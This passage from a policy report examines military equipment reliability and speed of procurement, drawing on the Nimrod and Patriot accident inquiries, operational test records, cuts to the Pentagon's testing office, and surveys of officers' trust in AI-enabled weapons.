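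The ministry was cutting spending at the time. The organisation that supported aircraft in service had a target of reducing its output costs by 20 percent in five years, on top of reductions across the defence budget. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits. A former senior officer told the inquiry that officers who wanted to get ahead once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget. Haddon-Cave found that leaders of the Nimrod project team gave the safety case too little attention because they were absorbed by cuts and reorganisation. This closely matches the multitask problem, because superiors could measure savings every year but not the fires that had been avoided. However, the measured task was saving money, so the crash is evidence about how institutions reward people and hardly any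 evidence about the effect of users' demands for speed.

### An automatic mode from another system

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system with a radar, launchers and a control station for its crew. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode is therefore faster but gives operators less control.

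In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the designers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Safeguard could shoot at nearly anything it detected, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 supported the view that the automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, because it could not reliably handle unusual cases. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies, and some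 people in the Army had favoured it as the normal way to operate Patriot.

Units came to need Patriot's automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991. The steps in intercepting a ballistic missile follow one another too quickly for people to carry out, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Patriot's record in that war was mixed. A GAO investigation cited in Ding (2024) found that a software problem led to a failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. By Hawley's account, the Army nonetheless came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of using it without preparation and argued the point, without success, with the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and their training.

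### Two friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, intercepting eight and probably the ninth. Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such missiles, so the crew was permitted to fire, given the information it had. A working identification system, in which ground units send a coded query and friendly aircraft answer automatically, should have prevented the shot. The Defense Science Board found that this equipment performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled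 that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

As a safeguard, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that officers could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, a ready launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile there, and locked on to the F-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

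The safeguard failed because it worked through a separate switch. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the design gave operators few chances to influence the sequence once it began. Directive 3000.09 now requires understandable controls and a clear display of a system's status, both of which could have helped a Patriot crew in 2003.

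The Board identified two weaknesses besides the identification equipment. Different air defence systems shared little information, so a battery could be operating almost alone. Crews had also learned to trust the software, whose largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, however, there were about 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

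### Why the crews deferred

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias. Both crews had done what their training and their commanders' expectations had prepared them to do.

His explanation begins with that training, which was short for so complex a system and rewarded crews for performing set drills correctly. Crews seldom practised deciding that the machine was wrong. Supervision is also difficult in itself. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was pessimistic, because people are poor at watching a system that nearly always works and then taking over in seconds, a weakness that experimenters have also studied. He concluded that an automated system with a badly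 trained crew is in effect fully automated. For about twenty years the Pentagon had required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and in practice a person in the seat satisfied the rule.

Evidence of users' preferences can reflect what they were told about a system. Before 2003, Patriot crews trusted the automatic mode, and a survey would have recorded that trust. But they trusted it because the Army had assured them the software was reliable, so their trust is weak evidence of what they would have chosen had they known how the software handled ambiguous tracks.

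Hawley has a stake in this account, because the accidents vindicated his 1992 paper, but the Board reached similar conclusions about trust and automatic procedures. The weakness came from the designers and from the Army, which adopted their mode without asking whether it suited the airspace over Iraq. The near misses, the paper and the failures in exercises each gave the Army a reason to fix the weakness.

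The fixes to Patriot after 2003 were partial. First the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, withdrew permission to fire, even in self-defence, which could have left troops exposed if more missiles had come. Later the Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Training did not become much longer, crews still changed jobs before they were fully proficient, and as late as 2017 Hawley reported similar mistakes in operational tests when events did not follow the script. Britain went further after the Nimrod crash. According to DE&S, the ministry's procurement body, the review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates defence aviation independently of the people who buy and fly the aircraft.

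### The Land Rovers that stayed too long

Slow procurement also contributed to the loss of XV230. Haddon-Cave judged that the aircraft would probably no longer have been flying in September 2006 if its replacement, the Nimrod MRA4, had not been so late.

Delay did more visible harm in southern Iraq, where British troops patrolled in Snatch Land Rovers, lightly armoured vehicles that gave poor protection against roadside bombs. The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, published its findings on Britain's role in the war in 2016. According to The Herald's report on the findings, work to find an additional protected vehicle had begun before 2002, but the Ministry of Defence ordered one only in July 2006, after ministers intervened. *UK inquiry blames equipment shortcomings for Iraq war failures* (Defense News, 2016) describes the order as several hundred American vehicles and says it came after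 heavy casualties in the Land Rovers. The inquiry concluded that the delays "should not have been tolerated", as quoted by the Atlantic Council.

Military chiefs had concentrated on a future generation of better vehicles. Money was not the obstacle, although it was the main cause of delay in nearly half of the urgent American purchases that GAO examined. The Iraq Inquiry lists the steps in between. A statement of requirement in October 2004 included the number of vehicles. In July 2005 an approvals board agreed to upgrade the remaining Snatches but warned that it had seen no operational analysis to support a way forward. In January 2006 the Army's senior board decided to raise its worries about the armoured fleet with a minister.

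Nobody could tell the inquiry whose job it had been to notice the problem. The Iraq Inquiry's *Military Equipment (Post-Conflict)* reports the ministry's view that there was "no simple answer", though the ministry thought the theatre commander should identify needs once a campaign was under way. The Courier's *Deadly delay to replace the coffin on wheels* reports that Chilcot called this lack of clarity unacceptable. The rules let soldiers request upkeep through an urgent channel for spares, parallel to the one for new equipment, and the organisation with the 20 percent savings target ran the spares channel.

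Even after heavier vehicles began to arrive, ministers continued to receive advice that the Snatch was "mission critical" because of its low profile, manoeuvrability and carrying capacity. A senior general thought that withdrawing it would restrict patrols' movement and reduce their awareness of their surroundings. The casualties were well known by then, so this is one of the few cases in which commanders knowingly gave up protection for capability. They may have been right, since a patrol that cannot enter a narrow street or talk to people on it may not be able to do its job. But the advice came from senior officers, and the soldiers riding in the vehicle might have chosen differently.

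### What inquiries cannot count

An inquiry can trace how a misread order from a battalion headquarters led to the shootdown of an aircraft, which a table of failure rates would not show. Because an inquiry starts from an accident that has already happened, it cannot establish how often such accidents occur.

The Patriot's error rate depends on what the accidents are compared with. The system engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit the wrong target. Measured against 41,000 friendly sorties, it shot down one aircraft in 20,500. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which puts the chance of a fatal mistake at about one in a million observations or less. All three figures are correct, so critics and defenders of automation could each cite the one that supports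 their case.

Testers could not realistically have verified the per-sortie figure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that Patriot shot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 sorties would have taken about 61,000 sorties without a mistake, one and a half times as many as were flown in the war. But the faults that contributed to the accidents were common. The identification equipment failed repeatedly in exercises, and the Nimrods had leaked fuel for years. Even a single unit could have noticed those faults, which weakens the argument that users cannot see rare dangers, provided that someone acts on what they report.

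The Nimrod inquiry also lacks cases to compare against. Engineers made at least sixty urgent modifications in 1982, and a full inquiry has examined only one. That doesn't imply a failure rate of one in sixty, because no one followed up the rest and Haddon-Cave blamed a later modification. The savings target and the reorganisations applied to all the RAF's aircraft, so they cannot alone explain why a Nimrod caught fire. Haddon-Cave found twelve parallels between the causes of this loss and those of the space shuttle Columbia, but organisations with tired staff, shrinking budgets and heavy use of slide presentations also run for years without a fatal accident. Offices receive many warnings and no one reviews the ones that came to nothing, so the inspectors' report of 1998 and Hawley's paper of 1992 look prescient partly because disasters followed.

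Governments also choose which harms to investigate. An aircraft that explodes with 14 people on board gets its own review, while vehicle rollovers, which kill a few soldiers at a time, are usually just recorded in a table. Deaths from delay are spread over years and attributed to the enemy. The families of soldiers who died in Snatch Land Rovers waited until 2016 for official findings on the delay, which came as part of an inquiry into the whole war. Accident inquiries are therefore likely to produce more evidence against haste than against delay, regardless of which does more harm.

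## Test records: whether slower programmes are more reliable

An accident inquiry cannot establish a failure rate, and the auditors of urgent purchases had no ordinary purchases to compare them with. Operational tests provide some of this missing information. Before a major American weapon goes into full production, ordinary troops use it in conditions meant to resemble combat. Since 1983, an independent office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, known as DOT&E, has overseen these tests and reported the results to Congress.

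Testers judge whether a system is effective, meaning that it can accomplish its missions when everything on it works, and whether it is suitable, meaning that it works when troops need it and units can keep it working. Reliability is part of suitability, along with maintenance, safety, training and several other things. The National Research Council panel that also looked at payments for reliability thought effectiveness should come first, because a system that cannot do its job is useless even if it rarely breaks, but that the Pentagon had taken this ranking too far.

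### Mean time between failures

The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures, or operating hours divided by the number of failures. If the imaginary brigade's vehicle-finding software runs for 1,200 hours across all its computers and crashes ten times, its mean time between failures is 120 hours. If crashes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance that a computer runs for t hours without one is e^(−t/120), which is about 90 percent for a twelve-hour shift but only 37 percent for 120 hours. Doubling the mean time to 240 hours would raise the chance of a shift without a crash to 95 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the mean time is at least 240 hours would take about 720 operating hours without a crash.

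The analysts also care how long a failure lasts. If a computer runs for an average of 120 hours between failures, and each failure puts it out of action for 80 hours while a part arrives, it is available 60 percent of the time. Raising the average time between failures to 240 hours would increase that to 75 percent. Leaving the software as it was and delivering the part in 20 hours would increase it to 86 percent. Spares can therefore make up for poor reliability, but they cost money. In 2009 the director of DOT&E calculated what better reliability would have saved over 20 years on two models of the Navy's Seahawk helicopter. An extra 2.4 hours between failures would have saved $592.3 million on one model, and an extra 3.6 hours would have saved $107.2 million on the other.

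The result also depends on what testers count as a failure. Measures for the F-35 fighter include the flight hours between critical failures, between maintenance events and between part removals, and the same aircraft can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### How often programmes met their goals

A Defense Science Board task force (2008) investigated why so many programmes were failing operational tests. About half of those that had finished initial operational testing since 2000 were ineffective, unsuitable or both, and the most common shortcoming was poor reliability. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008), a presentation by a Pentagon testing official, reports that as many as 80 percent of programmes for some kinds of equipment failed on suitability. These programmes had mostly gone through the deliberate process,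 with written requirements and years of development.

The National Research Council collected several counts, made at different times:

| Period | What testers counted | Share that met reliability requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of the largest programmes | 41% |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of the largest programmes | 20% |
| 1997–2006 | The Army's largest systems | About a third |
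| 2006–2011 | 52 systems that DOT&E evaluated for Congress | 50% |

Other counts show lower failure rates. Of 170 systems that DOT&E had overseen since 1985, 30 percent had failed to demonstrate their required reliability. Slides from a conference of the defence industry association NDIA put the share of unsuitable systems, up to 2008, at 28 percent. These figures probably differ from those in the table because they measure different things. The first two rows count tests, and a system may fail one test and pass a later one. The largest programmes may also attempt the hardest engineering. Even on the lowest count, more than a quarter of systems that went through the slow route fell short of the reliability or suitability the Pentagon had asked for.

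Poor test results had few consequences. Half of the 52 systems missed their reliability threshold, and DOT&E judged 30 percent unsuitable, but the Pentagon cancelled none of them. Some of the misses may have been small or easy to fix, but the Defense Science Board found that the officials who certified systems as ready for testing usually knew about major shortcomings and seldom delayed the test because of them.

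The Navy's results come closest to a direct comparison of capability and reliability. In 264 operational tests between fiscal years 1999 and 2007, testers found 85.6 percent of programmes effective and 67.4 percent suitable. Programmes failed on suitability more than twice as often as on effectiveness. Some of the difference arises because suitability covers many qualities, which gives a programme more ways to fail. Still, the same programmes more often produced a system that could do its job than one that units could keep running.

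### What went wrong in development

The Defense Science Board traced the trouble to the 1990s. Until then, many development programmes included reliability growth, a cycle in which engineers test a design from the start, find what breaks, fix it and test again. In the second half of the decade the Pentagon dropped many of its military standards in favour of commercial practice, and most programmes stopped doing reliability growth. Congress cut the purchasing workforce in four successive defence acts. The Army's force of uniformed developmental testers, who try out equipment while engineers can still change it, fell from 1,836 soldiers to 61.

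The task force thought that the loss of experienced staff might have done more harm than the reforms themselves. DOT&E's 2008 annual report also traced poor reliability to early causes, namely vague reliability requirements and contracts that ignored reliability. Both concluded that a test at the end cannot make up for a failure to design for reliability at the start.

GAO's 2020 review examined seven major programmes, chosen partly because some had known problems, so the sample does not represent all purchases. The auditors checked them against four practices they had found at successful companies such as Ford and the engine maker Cummins.

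| Practice | Programmes that fell short |
|---|---|
| Involve reliability engineers early | F-22 fighter, Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle |
| Set realistic reliability requirements | F-22, F-35, V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft, Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle |
| Press contractors on reliability | F-35, V-22, Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle |
| Design for reliability throughout development | F-22, F-35, V-22, Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle |

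According to GAO's summary, the seven programmes did not consistently follow the practices, but the auditors did not name the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle or the VH-92A presidential helicopter under any of the four practices. Both began development after 2011, by which time the Pentagon and Congress had started to focus more on reliability.

The older programmes had serious problems in service. The Marine Corps flew its version of the V-22 in Iraq from 2007 to 2009, and mechanics took parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. At least 82 percent of the aircraft were required to be fit for a mission, but the three squadrons averaged 62 percent. Officials had based the reliability targets on earlier, simpler helicopters. The F-22's canopy lasted about 15 percent of its expected life in tests. More than eleven years after F-35 production began, none of its three versions had met the minimum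 target for two of the five reliability measures, and the contract included only two of the five measures.

The amphibious Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle is the clearest case of a programme putting capability ahead of reliability. Marine Corps officials told GAO that reliability had not been a priority, and the programme had concentrated on speed in the water, protection and firepower. Main computer failures froze the steering while the vehicle was afloat. The programme later hired more engineers and started again, but the Pentagon cancelled it, partly because of cost and delays.

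Two programmes tried paying contractors for reliability, a remedy on which the National Academies panel could find no research. The contractor for the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle could earn up to $16 million by demonstrating 80 percent of the required reliability before early production, but it put too few engineers on the problem and missed the target. The F-35's maker could earn a fee for keeping aircraft available, but it did not try to earn the fee by improving the aircraft because redesign would have cost too much. Two cases prove little, and these do not show that a larger payment at the design stage would fail, because in both the payment was smaller than the cost of the work or came too late.

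### The Predator

The Predator drone skipped most of this process. It began in 1994 as a technology demonstration, which let commanders try out fairly mature equipment before the services had written full requirements or planned for spares and training. It flew that summer, and by 1995 it was flying surveillance over Bosnia. Commanders liked it, and the Air Force took over the programme and began buying the drones. The Predator did not undergo initial operational testing until 2000, after it had flown in two Balkan conflicts.

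In October 2001 DOT&E reported that the Predator was neither effective nor suitable. It performed well only in daylight and clear weather, broke down too often, lost contact with its operators in rain and was hard to operate. That month, armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan and commanders wanted more of them. By 2011 the Air Force was flying about 50 round-the-clock patrols with Predators and the larger Reaper, up from about a dozen in 2007.

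The accident record confirmed the testers' warning about breakdowns. In the early 2000s the Predator had roughly 30 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, about ten times the rate of the F-16 fighter. The rate fell to about five by the early 2010s, but by then nearly half of the Predators the Air Force had bought had been in serious accidents.

This does not show that the commanders undervalued reliability. Crashes were frequent enough for any unit to notice, so commanders had already seen the main fault when they asked for more drones. A crash killed no crew, and a Predator cost a small fraction of the price of a fighter, so a commander could sensibly prefer a drone that might crash to having no view of the road. The falling accident rate also fits the pattern of fielding early and repairing later, and heavy demand probably helped by keeping the fleet funded. The commanders knew less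 about how the drone would perform in bad weather or against an enemy with air defences, where the testers' criticisms mattered more.

### Haste or habit

Urgency cannot be the main reason for poor reliability, because the worst result in the National Research Council's figures is for 1996 to 2000, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The F-22 and V-22 each spent more than a decade in development and still missed their reliability targets. Congress and the Pentagon made the cuts of the 1990s to save money.

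Haste made reliability problems worse in some cases. The Defense Science Board wrote that after September 2001 the services sometimes gave up rigorous testing to meet schedules, and that the Army's rapid fielding efforts had cut back cold-weather and tropical tests. The Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle had an accelerated schedule, and its managers dropped 7,500 miles of reliability driving to reach the next phase sooner, expecting to make repairs later. The Army had also based the design on an existing vehicle whose transmission had known problems. Of the three newer programmes that GAO reviewed, this was the only one with an accelerated schedule and the only one the auditors faulted by name. This is consistent with speed reducing reliability, but a comparison of three programmes is weak evidence.

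A better explanation for the wider pattern is who pays when equipment breaks. GAO noted that commercial manufacturers bear most of that risk, through warranty claims and damaged reputations. On the F-22, the Pentagon took on most of the financial risk and chose to spend development money on qualities other than reliability. It later budgeted an unplanned additional $400 million, partly to bring the aircraft up to its basic reliability requirement. Like units on short tours, programme managers who save money during development have usually left by the time the maintenance bills arrive.

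Operators hardly appear in these accounts. Programme offices, contractors and Congress made the choices that auditors criticised. However, test reports do not record what operators asked for, and Marines may have wanted speed in the water as much as their buyers did.

The test record also cannot show that urgent purchases are as reliable as ordinary ones. Testers measure each system against its own requirement, so a fighter with an ambitious reliability target can fail while still breaking down less often than a truck with no target. The record does show that the deliberate process sets a low standard of reliability, so a buyer who forgoes an urgent purchase to wait for it has no assurance of getting something dependable.

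### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate every function that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the original 126 posts were filled.

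Staffing recovered unevenly. The land warfare team, which would oversee most of what the Army buys, went from 19 posts before the cut to five in January 2026, while the cyber team went from ten to nine. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also reports that the reorganisation abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. The 92 removals therefore overstate the loss of oversight. Still, the office went from about two programmes for each authorised post before the staff cut to nearly four in January 2026, counting administrative posts. Action officers,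 who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more systems, some in fields they did not know, and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Coverage is thinnest on the Pentagon's fast track, the middle tier of acquisition. Congress created this route in 2015 for systems that the services can field within about five years, and exempted it from most of the ordinary rules on requirements and purchasing. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its work on them. The action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes. GAO asked Congress to consider stating explicitly in law that DOT&E must oversee the fast track.

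Hegseth gave efficiency and speed as his reasons. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November he stated the general principle as "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The timing example supports part of his argument, but it supports the cuts only if testing accounted for much of the wait. The department had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August. DOT&E had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the changes affected testing.

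GAO reported a greater risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not identify a system that had reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Its evidence for this risk came mainly from the action officers, who have an interest in a larger office, and the audit ended about a year after the cuts began, too early for most faults to appear. The history of the 1990s makes the warning plausible, but most of the staff lost then were engineers and testers who worked on systems during development, when they could still influence the design, whereas DOT&E mostly judges the result. A smaller DOT&E may therefore do less damage to reliability than to assurance, the knowledge of how well equipment works. A unit that knows its drone loses contact in rain can plan around the weather, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had no such warning about the automatic mode. With fewer programmes on the list,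 the Pentagon will also record fewer failures, even if the equipment gets no better.

Testing can start before the end of a programme. In a separate review of testing policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the services involve testers when they plan a purchase and keep collecting the views of the people who will use the system. The department accepted seven, accepted five in part and rejected one.

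### The office for responsible AI

For AI, the Pentagon has a second source of assurance in its Responsible AI programme, which covers the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems. In its 2022 plan, the department presented this work as a way to speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines how the programme has fared as the department pushes for faster development.

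The Chief Digital and AI Office had authority for ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office reorganised after its move under the Pentagon's research chief. The council that coordinates the work across the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The council's lapse and some of the unfinished work predate the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused them.

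The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but it may not act on them quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier audit with the same main title, recommended that the department define who does what on AI. The department agreed then too, and in August 2026 it expected to finish in April 2027.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each, out of 378 uses that the department had counted. The ten systems were hand-picked, so they cannot represent the rest. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases, respondents said none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles. An Air Force respondent said that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms behind their models.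 Three respondents did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's outputs once it was in use. For software like the brigade's, that monitoring may be the only way to discover that a model that worked in the desert no longer works in the snow.

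## Surveys and experiments: what military users say they want

Auditors and testers seldom recorded what operators had asked for, but other researchers have asked military users directly what they want. Researchers can tell respondents how often a system fails before they answer, so these studies can come closer than any audit to showing what informed users would want.

### Ground controllers and drones

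In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American ground controllers and observers (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). Controllers are front-line specialists who direct air strikes, and observers help them with targeting information. They described scenarios with risks to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission or civilians, and asked respondents whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone.

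Most respondents preferred the crewed aircraft. Askonas and Howard, who criticised the survey on the defence website War on the Rocks, cite 63 percent for missions with high risk to both aircrew and ground troops. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), another critical reply, reports that almost 90 percent preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high.

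The reasons had a lot to do with people. Schneider and Macdonald's *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (2016) reports that controllers wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning a pilot who specialised in supporting ground troops and flew low enough to share the danger. Respondents also wrote in the names of aircraft unprompted. Of more than 100 such entries, 48 percent named the A-10, a slow attack plane built to support troops, and 9 percent named the F-16. They admired the A-10's gun and its ability to stay overhead, but one controller said that the pilot mattered more than the aircraft.

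Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. They could not find the point at which confidence turned into trust. Controllers with more experience of drones were slightly more favourable to them, but the difference could be due to chance.

Anderson and colleagues, who include Predator and Reaper pilots, responded with combat records. In the fight against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes landed close enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk of injury. They argued that controllers who distrusted drones would not have requested such strikes. But that figure covers only drone strikes. Learning what controllers preferred would require knowing how often they chose the drone for a close strike when a crewed aircraft was also available.

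Their objections to the sample are stronger. Observers are not qualified to direct strikes, and roughly half of the Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed planes. The survey also predates most of the campaign against Islamic State, in which drones proved effective in city fighting. Askonas and Howard added that hardly any respondent could have been on a mission as dangerous as the ones described.

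Nobody gave the controllers failure rates for either kind of aircraft, so their answers mix doubts about reliability with other concerns. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, attributed much of the distrust to the narrow "soda straw" view through a drone's camera, which better engineering could widen. Even so, people whose lives depended on the aircraft cared about who controlled it, which specifications such as speed and payload don't capture.

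### How a choice experiment works

A choice experiment is meant to measure what people would give up to get the things they want, which a list of those things does not show. Respondents choose between two systems, then repeat this with other pairs. The researcher sets each feature of each system at random, so systems that share one feature differ in everything else only by chance. Averaging over many choices then isolates the effect of that feature.

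Suppose the imaginary brigade's analysts choose between versions of their vehicle-finding software that differ in the share of vehicles found, the share of flights on which the software runs, and the delivery date. They pick a version 60 percent of the time when it runs on nine flights in ten, and 40 percent of the time when it runs on seven in ten. The extra reliability therefore raises a version's chance of being picked by 20 percentage points. If each month of delay lowers that chance by 4 points, the analysts would wait about five months for the extra reliability. An official could compare those five months with a calculation of how long it is sensible to wait, to see whether the analysts undervalue reliability.

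*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind with senior American officers. In October 2023, Lushenko showed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges AI-enabled military technologies, one at a time, in a fictional war against a strong enemy. Each officer rated nine technologies from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The technologies varied in nine features, including their precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and how much the technology contributed to the mission. Lushenko's Modern War Institute article on the same survey, *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings.

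Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 equals one step on the original scale.

| Change in the technology | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Partial human control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
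| Fewest to most civilian deaths | −0.31 | −1.24 |

The first row compares officers' trust in technologies with maximum and moderate precision, averaged across all other features. The average rating was 0.70 for maximum precision, or 3.8 on the five-point scale, and 0.59 for moderate precision, or about 3.4. The difference is a little under half a point on the five-point scale.

Comparing the rows shows that a high contribution to the mission, which adds 0.05, does not make up for the 0.09 lost when people give up control. Maximum precision does, so an officer would trust a fully autonomous, highly precise system about as much as a moderately precise one that people partly control. This assumes that the effects simply add up, which they don't always do. Officers were especially wary of full autonomy in systems that carry out strikes. They also trusted fully manual systems less than those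 with shared control, so they did not want as much control as possible.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The officers rated a technology lower if it caused civilian deaths, however much it helped the mission, contrary to the argument that users give little weight to harm to outsiders. Some described the trade-off explicitly. One distrusted any system that might kill a thousand or more civilians to save two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

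Precision in this survey meant few false identifications, which overlaps with reliability but leaves out breakdowns, spare parts and performance in unfamiliar conditions. None of the nine features concerned speed of delivery or operation. The officers gave accuracy and control more weight than mission success, but the survey included no question about whether they would wait a year for a system with those properties.

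### Cadets, staff officers and soldiers on exercise

Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets training at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This is the clearest case in these studies of users accepting errors in return for capability. The cadets will lead small units years before they could attend a war college, so they may resemble the operators of battlefield software more than colonels do. But few cadets have seen combat, where they would face the consequences of a wrong identification.

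Officers can also support military AI more than they trust it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) reports another survey at the two war colleges, also from October 2023, which divided officers into five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions under either human or machine oversight, and the fifth read a version without these details. Trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight was 18.8 percent below the fifth group's level, and support fell by about as much. For tactical decisions under machine oversight, however, support rose by around 6.5 percent, and officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

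Lushenko suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, and may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that they would not choose. If he is right, an office that measured demand by officers' approval would find strong demand for a system that its future commanders do not expect to perform reliably. Purchase and usage data can also show demand for a system that its users do not expect to perform reliably.

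Finnish officers answered similarly. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course, 69 percent of those invited, in 2023 and 2025. Many would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Yet in autumn 2025 most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would give the enemy the advantage. These positions conflict when testing delays use, and the survey did not ask what should happen then.

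Interviews give respondents more room to raise what matters to them. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a British study of AI in battlefield command, drew on interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people responsible for adopting AI. It lists technological limits and legal accountability among the main problems. Because only some of the interviewees were practitioners, the study is weak evidence of what operators think.

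DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) draws on interviews with soldiers who had tested drones in a ten-day Army exercise. They talked about capability, reliability, weight and the desert conditions. One manufacturer said its drone was connected to the Army's new command network, but the soldiers interviewed either said the drones were not connected or did not know. Operators noticed what they had to carry and repair, but knew less about how the equipment fitted into a larger system.

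### Accepting and rejecting an AI's advice

Users who want control over a system do not always exercise it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to stop a launch, but their training had taught them to trust the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it.

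Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people take such advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds a teammate then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

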